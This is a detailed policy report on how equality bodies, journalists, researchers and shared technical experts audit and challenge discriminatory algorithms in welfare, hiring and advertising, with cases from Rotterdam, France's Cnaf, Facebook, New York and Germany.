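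The Finnish ombudsman is an *equality body*, a public institution that promotes equal treatment and helps people who experience discrimination. Every EU country must have at least one. Article 77 of the AI Act gives new powers to equality bodies and other public authorities that enforce fundamental rights. If they need to, they can obtain the documents that the Act requires companies and public bodies to keep about high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending.

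If the documents are not enough to show whether a system has violated anyone's rights, *Article 77, EU AI Act* allows the body to ask the *market surveillance authority*, the national regulator that enforces the AI Act, to organise technical tests. The regulator must arrange the tests within a reasonable time and involve the body closely. For example, an equality body could ask it to test whether a hiring system scores applications differently when only the applicant's sex changes.

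The regulator has wider access than the equality body. Under the amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), the regulator is entitled to the data that a company used to train and test a high-risk system. It can also demand the source code, but only if it needs the code to assess compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. The equality body therefore depends on the regulator for most of the technical work. The equality body must also keep what it learns confidential, so it may not be able to pass the documents to someone who wants to sue.

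In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that rights bodies should request documents through the regulator instead of directly from the company. Mondaq, a legal news site, says the aim is to streamline cooperation between rights bodies and regulators. A regulator may more easily get an answer from a reluctant company, but a slow regulator could delay an urgent complaint.

Article 77 will be of limited use for now. The EU has postponed the main duties on high-risk systems, so companies do not yet have to produce many of the documents an equality body would want to see. The article also creates no right to compensation and does not let these bodies order a deployer to stop using a system. They must rely on any powers they have under national law, or persuade a regulator or court to act.

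Some of these powers are weak. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) reports in *The contribution of national fundamental rights bodies* (2026) that governments may ignore recommendations from ombudsmen and human rights institutions, and that equality bodies differ greatly in their ability to go to court. New EU rules let equality bodies ask public authorities how they have responded to a recommendation. Few people know these bodies exist, so many complaints never reach them.

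Rights bodies are also short of money. FRA found that governments often give them new tasks without enough extra funding. Belgium's federal government agreed in 2025 to cut the budget of the equality body Unia by 25%. The Law Society Gazette's *‘More resources needed for AI regulators’* reports that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties believes the data protection regulator is the only Irish rights body with the necessary expertise in AI. The council doubts that training would quickly solve the problem, because existing staff already have too much work.

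*How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (Mittelstadt, 2024) guides equality bodies on using the Act. The Council of Europe's *Upholding equality and non-discrimination by equality bodies* describes a project to prepare equality bodies in Belgium, Finland and Portugal for their work under Article 77 of the Act.

Few figures are available for comparing budgets and staff across Europe. An EU measure on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, introduces common indicators of equality bodies' human, technical and financial resources, and national governments will have to report on these to the Commission. Unless the figures separate AI specialists from other staff, they will not show which bodies could examine a hiring or credit model themselves.

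## Audits by journalists, researchers and campaign groups

Article 77 would let equality bodies ask for technical tests of high-risk systems. Journalists, academics and campaigners have run such tests for years without official power, mostly because bias becomes visible only when someone compares many people's results.

Suppose a hiring system selects 30% of applicants from one group and 25% of equally qualified applicants from another. It rejects 75 of every 100 applicants in the second group, and would still have rejected 70 of them at the first group's rate. Only five were rejected because of the difference, and nothing in their rejection emails sets them apart from the other 70.

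To detect the gap, an auditor needs enough people to make chance an unlikely explanation. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no real difference (the *significance level*) and want an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists (the *power*). If the two selection rates are *p1* and *p2*, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)².

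The 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and the 0.84 to the power. For rates of 30% and 25%, each group needs about 1,250 people. Detecting a ten-point gap (30% against 20%) takes only about 290 per group, but detecting a two-point gap (30% against 28%) takes about 8,100.

A single applicant cannot show any of this. Even campaigners with 100 applicants from each group would detect the five-point gap only about one time in eight. The auditor also has to know which group each applicant belongs to, and the lack of age data has already caused problems for the plaintiffs' expert in the Workday case.

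### Five ways to test a system from outside

| Method | What the auditor does | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired test applications | Sends applications that differ in one characteristic, such as the name | That the characteristic changed the response | Cannot usually tell whether software or a person responded |
| Scraping | Uses a program to copy what a website displays | Patterns in prices, adverts or search results | Misses the reasons, and anything the site does not display |
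| Donated user data | Collects records or screen contents from volunteers | What real people saw, or how a company treated them | Volunteers may differ from other users |
| Records requests | Uses freedom of information or data protection law | How the system works and what the deployer knew | Slow, and the deployer may withhold the key parts |
| Access to the model | Runs real or invented cases through it | Exactly how an input changes the score | Does not show how staff use the score |

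Paired tests need many applications because employers ignore most of them. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points, and a fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the lost replies. The researchers assigned the names at random, so differences in qualifications cannot explain the gap.

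An auditor with access to the model can avoid most of this sampling problem by scoring the same person twice, with one detail changed. Very few outsiders get that access. Sometimes staff give the first warning instead. In Alsace, former employees of a start-up have accused it of building recruitment software that rejected women, older people and applicants of African origin. The company disputes this, according to Boursorama's *Ni femmes, ni profils "exotiques"* (2026).

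### Inside Rotterdam's fraud model

From 2017 to 2021 Rotterdam used a model to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients for their risk of breaking the rules. The model used 315 pieces of information, including age, sex, language skills and case workers' comments on people's appearance. Each year the city investigated about 1,000 of the people with the highest scores, sometimes by searching their homes, and they could lose their benefits over small errors.

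*Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues) explains how the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model. It spent nearly two years sending records requests to governments across Europe. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam handed over a working model with its code. The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy, but then sent charts that accidentally included it, without names or postcodes. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) observes that most municipalities are less forthcoming. Other auditors therefore can't count on repeating this success.

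The journalists made two copies of the data, changed everyone's sex to male in one and female in the other, and ran both through the model. Any difference in a person's score had to come from that change. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to fall in the high-risk group, which the journalists defined as the top tenth of scores. In the same test for language skills, people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to fall in that group as people with good Dutch.

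In a simple comparison, parents' share of the high-risk group was about 1.7 times their share of the data. When the journalists changed the data so that everyone had one child and left everything else the same, the excess fell from about 70% to 9%, so most of the original gap came from other things that parents had in common. Combinations of characteristics had much larger effects. A migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be in the high-risk group as a single Dutch man.

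The model was also not very accurate. By the city's own evaluation, it was 50% better than choosing people at random. Random checks found some breach of the rules in about 21% of cases, which implies roughly 32% among the people the model picked, so about two in three of them were investigated without having broken any rules. Age had the greatest influence on the score, but the training data contained only 52 people under 27, compared with about 880 in a representative sample.

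Lighthouse Reports could not test whether the model made more mistakes about some groups than others, because the city did not disclose who had actually broken the rules. The training data was also unusual, since about half the people in it had broken a rule. The journalists repeated their tests on artificial data and got mostly similar results.

Rotterdam accepted the audit's overall findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. It had changed the model's inputs four times before suspending it in 2021. The audit was published in 2023, so it can't have caused the suspension. An article carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund attributes the pause to an earlier review by government-backed auditors. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, by van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, instead dates the end of the system to 2023 and credits Lighthouse Reports. The investigation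 may have made a revival less likely, but by the city's own account the suspension came first.

### When two definitions of fairness conflict

Groups can receive different scores because a model is biased or because they break the rules at different rates. A dispute over this began in 2016, when the newsroom ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that a given score meant about the same risk of reoffending for both groups.

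Both can be right. Suppose a model assesses two groups of 1,000 welfare recipients, and 500 people in the first group and 200 in the second have broken a rule. In each group, the model flags 60% of the rule-breakers, and 60% of the people it flags are rule-breakers. It wrongly flags 200 of the 500 innocent people in the first group, or 40%, but only 80 of the 800 in the second, or 10%. A flag is equally likely to be correct in either group, yet innocent people in the first are four times as likely to face an investigation.

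When the underlying rates differ between groups, no adjustment can equalise every measure of fairness at once unless the model is perfect. An auditor therefore has to state which kind of fairness the test measures and why it matters to the people affected. The recorded rates can also be misleading. If a city has mostly investigated young men, its files will contain more violations by young men, whether or not they break the rules more often.

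### From a records request to France's highest administrative court

In France, campaigners used the records they obtained to bring a lawsuit. The welfare algorithm that Soizic Pénicaud investigated scores households so that the national family benefits fund, Cnaf, can decide which to check. Cnaf would not release the code of the version it was using, but La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, published an analysis in November 2023.

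The calculation was simple enough to explain to politicians. In Couturier, in *Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes de la CAF*, a written question to the government, a member of parliament described how the model gave each factor a weight between −0.81 and +0.89. It added the weights into a total, *s*, and converted this into a score between 0 and 1. The method is *logistic regression*, which uses the formula

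risk = 1 / (1 + e^−s).

A yes-or-no factor with the highest weight multiplied the estimated odds by about 2.4. Low income, unemployment and receiving disability benefits all raised the score.

The campaigners asked Cnaf to withdraw the system. Cnaf's director did not answer, so the request failed by default on 16 September 2024, according to the court application published by Amnesty International (2024). The next month, 15 organisations took the case to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that ten more have joined, including trade unions and a group for single mothers. In October 2025 the French ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, gave the court an opinion that the campaigners say confirmed the discrimination.

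Cnaf introduced a new model in January 2026 and, for the first time, published the code of the version in use. *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) explains that Cnaf left out nationality, sex, address and past checks to limit the risk of discrimination. Cnaf kept income and benefit amounts, and says that a model meant to find overpayments of more than €600 over six months cannot avoid using a household's economic situation. It attributes the new model to changes in how people declare their income and to its own ethics policy. The timing suggests that the lawsuit and publicity also played a part, at least in the decision to publish the code.

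Cnaf also says that the model selects fewer than 1% of its 31.5 million annual checks, but most of the 31.5 million are automatic data exchanges with other agencies. The model selects 6.5% of the 2.5 million checks in which staff ask for documents or meet the person, which is more than 160,000 a year.

The campaigners are not satisfied and want a ban and a referral to the EU's Court of Justice. They obtained an internal Cnaf study from 2025 in which, they say, Cnaf acknowledged the algorithm's discriminatory effects. La Quadrature du Net (2026) told the court that the study covered both the old and new models. The campaigners expected a hearing in spring 2026, but there appears to be no ruling yet.

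Even a complete victory would cover only one agency. 24matins' *France Travail et l'IA des contrôles, pourquoi le sujet crispe* (2026) reports that the national employment agency was testing an algorithm that used 26 criteria to choose which jobseekers to check, according to an internal document revealed in July. The algorithm could eventually profile more than six million people a month. The Netherlands had a similar problem after it phased out a fraud scorecard nationally in 2020. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* says records requests revealed that several municipalities were still using the same calculation in other software.

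### Facebook's adverts and Uber's dismissals

Several rounds of auditing Facebook led to more enforceable changes. In 2016 ProPublica bought a housing-related advert on the site and excluded people whom Facebook associated with African Americans, Asian Americans or Hispanics. Facebook approved the advert within 15 minutes. The company said its policies prohibited discrimination and promised better checks, but a year later ProPublica bought dozens of rental adverts that excluded similar groups. Facebook blamed a technical failure.

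Civil rights groups sued Facebook, and under a 2019 settlement it stopped advertisers from choosing the audience for housing, job and credit adverts by age, sex or postcode. But Facebook still chose who within the target audience saw each advert, and advertisers could not see when that choice skewed the audience. In *Discrimination through Optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) bought job adverts and gave Facebook the same target audience for each. Adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, while those for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female.

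Facebook did not report its users' race, so the researchers used public voter records from North Carolina, which list voters' race. They targeted Black voters in some regions and white voters in others, then worked out the audience's race from the regions where Facebook showed the advert. To test whether audiences differed only because users clicked on different adverts and the software responded to their clicks, the researchers also ran adverts with images so transparent that people could not see them but software could. The audiences still differed, so Facebook's automated reading of the images was at least part of the cause.

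In 2022 the Justice Department sued Facebook's owner, Meta, over housing adverts and settled the same day. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty under the housing law, and agreed to build a system that would make the audience that saw each housing advert more closely match the audience eligible to see it. An independent reviewer and a court were to monitor the results until June 2026. The government used the outside tests to allege a specific fault, but regulators and civil rights lawyers obtained the binding terms.

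Uber received a far larger penalty after a complaint that depended less on statistics. On 24 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined it €824.99 million for making automated decisions about its drivers. *Décisions automatisées*, a notice from the French regulator CNIL, traces the case to the same complaint by the Ligue des droits de l'Homme that led to the €10 million fine. Part of that complaint, which dates from 2020, concerned automated suspensions and dismissals. A regulator can decide whether software alone dismissed a driver by examining the company's procedures, without comparing thousands of people by race or sex, but the case still took six years.

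### Legal risks for auditors

Many websites' terms of service prohibit fake accounts and scraping, which several audit methods rely on. American researchers long feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law against hacking. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics who wanted to test job sites with invented profiles asked a federal court whether this would be a crime. The judge ruled that breaking a site's terms would not by itself violate the act. A company can still close an auditor's accounts or sue for breach of contract.

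In 2021, Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension collected the political adverts that volunteers saw. Facebook said a Federal Trade Commission order required it to protect users' privacy, but a senior official at the commission replied that the order did not prevent research in the public interest.

X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 after the campaign group published research critical of the platform. A federal judge dismissed the case the following year and found that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. But a small organisation can spend a large part of its budget on a lawsuit even if it wins, and others may drop a project after the first legal letter.

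One proposed protection is a *safe harbour*, a promise or law that shields researchers who follow set rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) ask AI companies not to sue or suspend people who test their models in good faith. They model the idea on existing protections for people who report security flaws. The main objection is that people can use "research" as a cover for misuse. For example, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on millions of Facebook users from an academic's personality quiz. A safe harbour therefore needs privacy rules and someone other than the company to decide who has followed them. A voluntary promise is also weaker than a law, because a company can withdraw it after an embarrassing result.

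### Access under the Digital Services Act

The EU gives researchers a right to data from very large platforms and search engines. *Researchers' access to data*, a guide from Romania's communications regulator, ANCOM, explains the two routes under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. Researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, can ask a platform for publicly accessible data. To get data that is not public, such as a user's past recommendations, they must be approved by a national regulator as *vetted researchers*.

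Both routes have been difficult. In the first year of access to public data, the Weizenbaum Institute found inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing this access.

The second route opened in late October 2025. One team applied for TikTok data as soon as it could and waited almost four months for an answer. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) reports that the request failed on five of seven points. Among other things, the team had not shown that it was sufficiently independent of commercial interests or could keep the data secure. Better paperwork might solve some of these problems, but it takes time and legal help that small groups often lack.

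*First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by 20 May 2026, but nobody had yet obtained data. The Commission had met the platforms on 19 May to help launch the first requests. An official said the process was improving as researchers received more guidance.

Article 40 will help some auditors much more than others. The European Commission (2025) says that vetted researchers must belong to a research institution, so a newsroom such as Lighthouse Reports would need an academic partner. The researchers must also study *systemic risks* in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content. The right does not cover data held by employers, banks or welfare offices, so it would not have helped anyone examine the models in Rotterdam or at Cnaf.

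### Audits that the deployer pays for

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers to commission a yearly independent bias audit of software that substantially helps them decide whom to hire or promote. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the software. The auditor cannot have helped to develop or use the software, but the employer or its supplier usually chooses and pays the auditor.

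The audit compares selection rates or scores by sex and by race and ethnicity. For selection rates, it divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to produce an *impact ratio*. If two groups have rates of 25% and 30%, the ratio for the first is 0.83, which would pass the American rule of thumb that treats anything below 0.8 as a warning sign. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a worrying result and continue to use the software while complying fully.

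A deployer's auditor has access to real applicants and outcomes, which outsiders rarely get. But the employer first decides whether the law applies, by judging how much its software influences decisions. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, since an employer that publishes nothing might not use such software or might have decided that the law doesn't cover its software.

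The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had the same difficulty. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the department's enforcement up to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The 17 cases were not proven violations, but the difference suggests that the city's reviews were superficial.

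Complaints could not replace better checks. Applicants often do not know that software has screened them, especially when employers fail to disclose it, according to a summary of the audit reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) lists misrouted complaints among the main failings. Fines of up to $1,500 for each day of unlawful use can add up, but only if someone notices the violation.

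The department has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such software affects employees. For now, employers do not have to test for age or disability bias, so a fully compliant audit need not test for the age discrimination that more than 15,000 people allege in the Workday case.

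## Technical experts shared by claimants

An outside audit can show that a system treats groups differently, but claimants still have to connect that finding to their own cases and defend it against the deployer's specialists. For this they usually need a technical expert, such as a statistician, a software engineer or a nurse who knows how home-care assessments work. The expert has four main tasks, and claimants can share the expert's work on some more easily than on others.

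### What the expert does

The expert first helps the lawyer decide what to ask for. If the lawyer asks for "the algorithm", the deployer may reply that it is a trade secret. An expert would instead ask which version the deployer was using on the day of the decision, what data and settings that version used, where the deployer set the cut-off score and how often staff overruled the result. Records that answer these questions are especially useful when a court lets the deployer keep its source code secret, as in the UnitedHealth case.

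The next task is to work out how the system reached its decisions. Suppose a state sets weekly hours of home care by starting with a fixed number and adding hours for each point on two scales, one for mobility problems and one for memory problems. The state refuses to disclose the numbers it uses, but three clients of a legal aid office share their results.

| Client | Mobility score | Memory score | Weekly hours |
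|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 28 |

Clients A and B differ only in mobility, so the two extra mobility points are worth six hours, or three hours each. Comparing A with C shows that each memory point is worth four hours. Subtracting these amounts from A's total leaves a fixed ten hours. A fourth client with scores of 3 and 2 should therefore get 27 hours. If the state gave that person only 19, it either made a mistake or considered something else.

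No client could have worked this out alone, because one result is not enough to find three unknown numbers. To recover a formula of this kind with *k* factors, an expert needs results from at least *k* + 1 people whose scores differ in suitable ways. A model trained on millions of past cases rarely reduces to a short formula, so the expert can usually only approximate it, and may need thousands of results or direct access to the model.

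The expert then looks for errors. The rule itself may be wrong, as with Robodebt's averaging, or the software may apply a reasonable rule incorrectly, as it did to people with cerebral palsy in Arkansas. In other cases the data about a person is wrong, or staff trust the result too much. The remedy depends on which of these happened.

Finally, the expert has to answer the deployer's expert by writing a report, responding to criticism and often testifying. An American federal judge can exclude an expert whose methods are unreliable, which may leave the claimants with no way to prove their case.

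### What claimants can reuse

| Task | What the next case can reuse | What the expert must do again |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting records | Lists of useful documents and data | Adapt them to the deployer and the court's limits |
| Working out the rule | Knowledge of a supplier's product | Check the version and settings |
| Looking for errors | Test programs and statistical methods | Run them on the new claimants' data |
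| Answering the other expert | Research and earlier testimony | Reply to the new report and testify |

The savings are therefore smaller than in the earlier example, where lawyers could share all $200,000 of the expert's work. If they could share only half of it, each of ten lawyers would pay $110,000, which is more than the $80,000 each expected to gain before paying the expert. Sharing works best when several deployers use the same product with similar settings.

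A judge who makes a company disclose confidential material also often forbids the claimants from using it in any other case, so an expert may have to ask another court for documents they have already read. Claimants can ask the judge to allow sharing with people in similar lawsuits. In *Foltz v. State Farm* (2003), the federal appeals court that covers California said it strongly favoured such access, partly because it avoids repeating the same discovery.

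### Experts paid by German employers

The law can require the deployer to pay for an expert whom claimants share. In Germany, employees can elect a *works council* to represent them within a company, and the employer must cover the council's necessary costs. Section 80(3) of the Works Constitution Act lets the council bring in an outside expert if it needs one. Since June 2021, the law has treated an expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI, so the employer can no longer dispute the need for one.

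The council must still agree with the employer on the expert, their task and their fee. If they can't agree, the council can go to a labour court, but this takes time. Lawyers who negotiate with works councils report that some arguments have moved from whether an expert is necessary to whether the proposed person is qualified. The council and employer can avoid repeating these arguments by agreeing on a permanent expert.

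An earlier ministry draft, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Förderung der Betriebsratswahlen und zur Stärkung der Betriebsräte*, would have applied the same rule to all information and communications technology. The final law covers only AI, which might not include arithmetic like Robodebt's. A council may therefore first have to show that a piece of software counts as AI, which is difficult before an expert has examined it.

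The German federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Förderung der Betriebsratswahlen und der Betriebsratsarbeit* (2021), put the cost of an expert at €833. That would pay for roughly a day's work, which is enough to explain a supplier's documents or prepare questions for management, but not for the kind of analysis in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, where the experts cost more than $40,000.

Works councils represent employees, so the law doesn't provide an expert to a rejected job applicant or a bank customer. A council can help applicants indirectly, because it has a say in the employer's guidelines for selecting staff, including guidelines drawn up with AI. But fewer than half of private-sector employees in Germany have a works council, and separate laws cover public-sector staff.

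Nobody appears to have published how many councils have used the AI rule, what they paid or what their experts found. Most of the evidence is about consultation in general. HUMAINE's *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI*, a model agreement from a research project in Bochum, uses Deutsche Telekom as an example of regulating AI through dialogue between management and employees. It is a useful guide for other companies, but one company chosen as a good example cannot show how well the approach usually works.

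In a 2023 comparison of contact centres in Germany and Norway, Virginia Doellgast and colleagues found that worker representatives had won limits on how managers used monitoring software. The representatives relied on legal rights to negotiate and on data protection law, so the study does not show how much outside experts contributed.

An OECD survey of more than 5,000 workers in finance and manufacturing, also published in 2023, found that people who worked with AI were more likely to report better working conditions if their employer consulted staff about new technology. Considerate employers may be more likely to consult their staff, so the finding does not prove that consultation caused the improvement.

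Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat (2025), has called the 2021 reform a first step and wants a wider update of works council law. It argues the existing rules no longer give councils enough influence over important company decisions. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, says by contrast that existing rules on employee participation already cover AI.

### Europe's new right for platform workers

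The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), gives platform workers' representatives more freedom to choose an expert. Article 13 allows them "an expert of their choice" if they need one to examine a proposal and give an opinion. A platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert, as long as the cost is proportionate. National governments may limit how often representatives can ask for an expert, but must ensure that the help remains effective.

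Other parts of the directive should give the expert evidence to examine. Platforms must tell workers' representatives the main factors an automated system uses and how much each one matters. They must also share their data protection assessment with the representatives and, at least every two years, evaluate how the system's decisions affect people. In a lawsuit, a court can order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential information.

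The right to a paid expert is much narrower than these rights to information. It applies when a platform plans to introduce an automated system or change one substantially. A courier who has already lost an account cannot use Article 13 to have an expert investigate the decision. In *The Platform Work Directive*, a guide for the European Trade Union Confederation, Wray (2026) urges governments to extend the right to all the directive's provisions on algorithms, and to workers outside the platform economy.

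Article 13 also covers only people who are legally employees. Representatives of self-employed couriers can obtain information about the system, but have no right to an expert at the platform's expense. A platform with thousands of self-employed couriers might argue that it has fewer than 250 "workers". The directive should make it easier for couriers to prove that they are employees, but they may have to win that dispute before the platform has to pay for an expert.

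Governments had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to a survey by the news site EUobserver cited in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). About ten others had finished consulting employers and unions or had published plans, and a few already met some of the requirements.

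Just before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, reported that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Until a country adopts the directive, a union generally can't enforce it against a private company. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reports that unions also worry some governments will use the process to weaken existing labour law.

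Italy's decree took effect on the day of the deadline, according to NT+ Lavoro's *Piattaforme, subordinazione fino a prova contraria* (2026). The draft sent to parliament in July, Camera dei Deputati's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante recepimento della direttiva (UE) 2024/2831* (2026), kept the 250-worker threshold and required the expert's cost to be proportionate to the complexity of the question. A national collective agreement, or an agreement with the platform, would set how often representatives could use an expert, so a platform could delay the right by refusing to agree.

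The penalties in the Italian draft were also small. A platform that failed to give workers' representatives full information about its systems would be fined €1,000 to €5,000 per violation, which might cost it less than the expert. Article 13 so far exists only in legal texts, so nobody can yet know how many representatives will use it or whether their experts will find anything.

### Cost, delay and confidentiality

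Employers often say that outside experts are too expensive and that the company already has enough specialists. They may also suggest that the works council educate itself or ask its union for help. The main reply is that the company's specialists may have chosen or built the system, so they are not well placed to look for its faults. Unions can help with general questions, but few have a specialist available for every company that introduces AI.

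Cost is a much stronger objection for a firm with 30 employees than for an international platform. The directive therefore makes only larger platforms pay, but this leaves representatives at smaller ones to find the money themselves. In France, when a works council appoints an expert on new technology, the employer generally pays 80% of the cost and the council 20%, which gives the council a reason to avoid commissioning unnecessary work.

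France also limits how long consultation can delay a proposal. A works council normally has one month to give its opinion, or two if it appoints an expert. But the employer can't ignore the process. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre ordered a company to suspend several AI tools because it had started to introduce them before the consultation was complete. The extra month may frustrate a business, but it is short compared with the years people have spent trying to stop faulty systems in court.

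An expert who works for several companies' employees might reveal one company's secrets to another, so confidentiality is a reasonable concern. German law extends the works council's duty of confidentiality to its experts. This protects the company, but an expert who finds a fault in widely used software may be unable to warn works councils elsewhere. A supplier could solve part of this problem by agreeing to one examination of its software that all its customers' works councils can use.

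### Forensic specialists for public defenders

Large public defender offices in the United States, which represent criminal defendants too poor to hire a lawyer, can also share experts by employing their own specialists or repeatedly hiring the same ones. Mansi and colleagues describe how difficult it is to build a case against forensic software, and sharing experts in this way could make it easier.

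The Legal Aid Society in New York has a unit that specialises in DNA evidence. Between 2011 and early 2017, the city's medical examiner used a program called the Forensic Statistical Tool in about 1,350 cases. The program estimated how likely it was that a mixture of several people's DNA included a suspect's. In 2015, after Legal Aid lawyers challenged the program, a Brooklyn judge refused to admit its results, although other judges had accepted them.

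In another case the following year, a federal judge ordered the city to let the defence examine the source code. Nathaniel Adams, a software expert for the defence, found that the program sometimes left data out of its calculations without any notice. The medical examiner's office defended the program's reliability. Adams's finding could have helped many other defendants, but the code remained under a secrecy order until ProPublica persuaded the judge to lift it in October 2017.

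In 2020 New York's highest court ruled that a trial judge should have held a hearing on the program's reliability before admitting its results. It still upheld the conviction because the other evidence was strong enough. So a shared expert can win the technical argument without changing the result for a particular defendant.

The evidence on public defenders' offices as a whole is better. From 1993, Philadelphia's courts assigned about one in five murder defendants to the public defender's office and the rest to court-appointed private lawyers. Because the assignment was close to random, James Anderson and Paul Heaton could compare the results fairly. In a 2012 study, they found that the public defenders reduced their clients' conviction rate by 19% and their expected prison time by 24%.

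The office's lawyers worked in teams and had investigators and other specialists on staff, while the appointed lawyers worked largely alone for low fees. The study supports sharing skills within a permanent organisation, but it can't separate the specialists' contribution from that of better-supported lawyers. It also covered murder cases, not disputes over software.

Many offices have much less help to share. A government census found that 40% of county-based public defender offices had no investigators on staff in 2007. Defendants at least have a constitutional right to a lawyer, and in *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985) the Supreme Court held that the state must sometimes provide an expert too. People who challenge a benefit cut or a rejected job application generally have neither right.

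### Networks for benefits lawyers

Charities and legal aid offices fill a small part of this gap. Legal Aid of Arkansas, the National Health Law Program and the research group Upturn run the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, which gives lawyers guides and case studies on benefits algorithms. In 2024 Kevin De Liban, who led the Arkansas home-care case, founded TechTonic Justice to help low-income people and their lawyers deal with AI.

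Such networks are useful partly because states copy each other's methods. Arkansas and Missouri both based their home-care systems on assessments from interRAI, an international group of researchers. A lawyer who knows which records matter in one state can therefore tell lawyers in another what to request. But each state chooses its own rules and cut-offs, so someone still has to calculate the local effects, as legal aid groups and researchers did in Missouri.

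A network can also make up for a restriction on group lawsuits. Since 1996, legal aid offices that receive money from the Legal Services Corporation, the main federal funder of civil legal aid, have been barred from class actions. These offices, which include Legal Aid of Arkansas, can still represent several people with the same problem and use one expert for all of them, and a ruling against the system can protect everyone else subject to it.

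The shortage of lawyers limits how much shared experts can achieve. The Legal Services Corporation estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their serious civil legal problems. A shared expert saves a lawyer time but is of little use to someone who can't find a lawyer. The networks do not appear to have published how many cases they have helped with or how those cases ended, so the evidence for them is mainly individual successes.

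### Experts appointed by the court

Under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an American federal judge can also appoint an expert who works for neither side. The judge can choose the expert or ask the parties to suggest one. Both sides can question the expert and still call their own experts. In most civil cases the judge decides how the parties split the cost, and can make a wealthy deployer pay most of it.

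American judges seldom use their power to appoint an expert. Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging surveyed federal trial judges for the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, and published the results in 1993. Only 86 of the 431 judges who replied had ever appointed an expert, and most of those had done so just once. Many saw appointing one as an exceptional step in a system where each side is supposed to present its own evidence.

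When judges do appoint an expert, the advice carries great weight. Cecil and Willging asked judges whether the outcome had been consistent with the expert's advice, and they said no in only two of 58 cases. This helps a claimant who has a sound case but can't afford an expert, but it also makes the choice of expert very important. Few people understand a particular kind of hiring or credit software well, and some of them may have worked for its suppliers.

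A neutral expert can serve thousands of claimants at once, but may conclude that they are wrong. In 1996 the judge coordinating federal lawsuits over silicone breast implants appointed four scientists to review the evidence on whether implants caused immune system diseases. Two years later they reported that the evidence did not support a link. The judge had their testimony recorded on video so that other courts could use it, which avoided much repeated work but seriously weakened the remaining claims.

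A court can also let many claimants benefit from one analysis without appointing a neutral expert. In *State v. Chun* (2008), New Jersey's supreme court considered a challenge to a machine that police used to test drivers' breath for alcohol. Experts for both sides examined the source code and found a fault that could affect the result when a driver gave a third breath sample. The court accepted the machine as generally reliable but required a correction. Other drivers in the state did not have to pay to repeat the examination.

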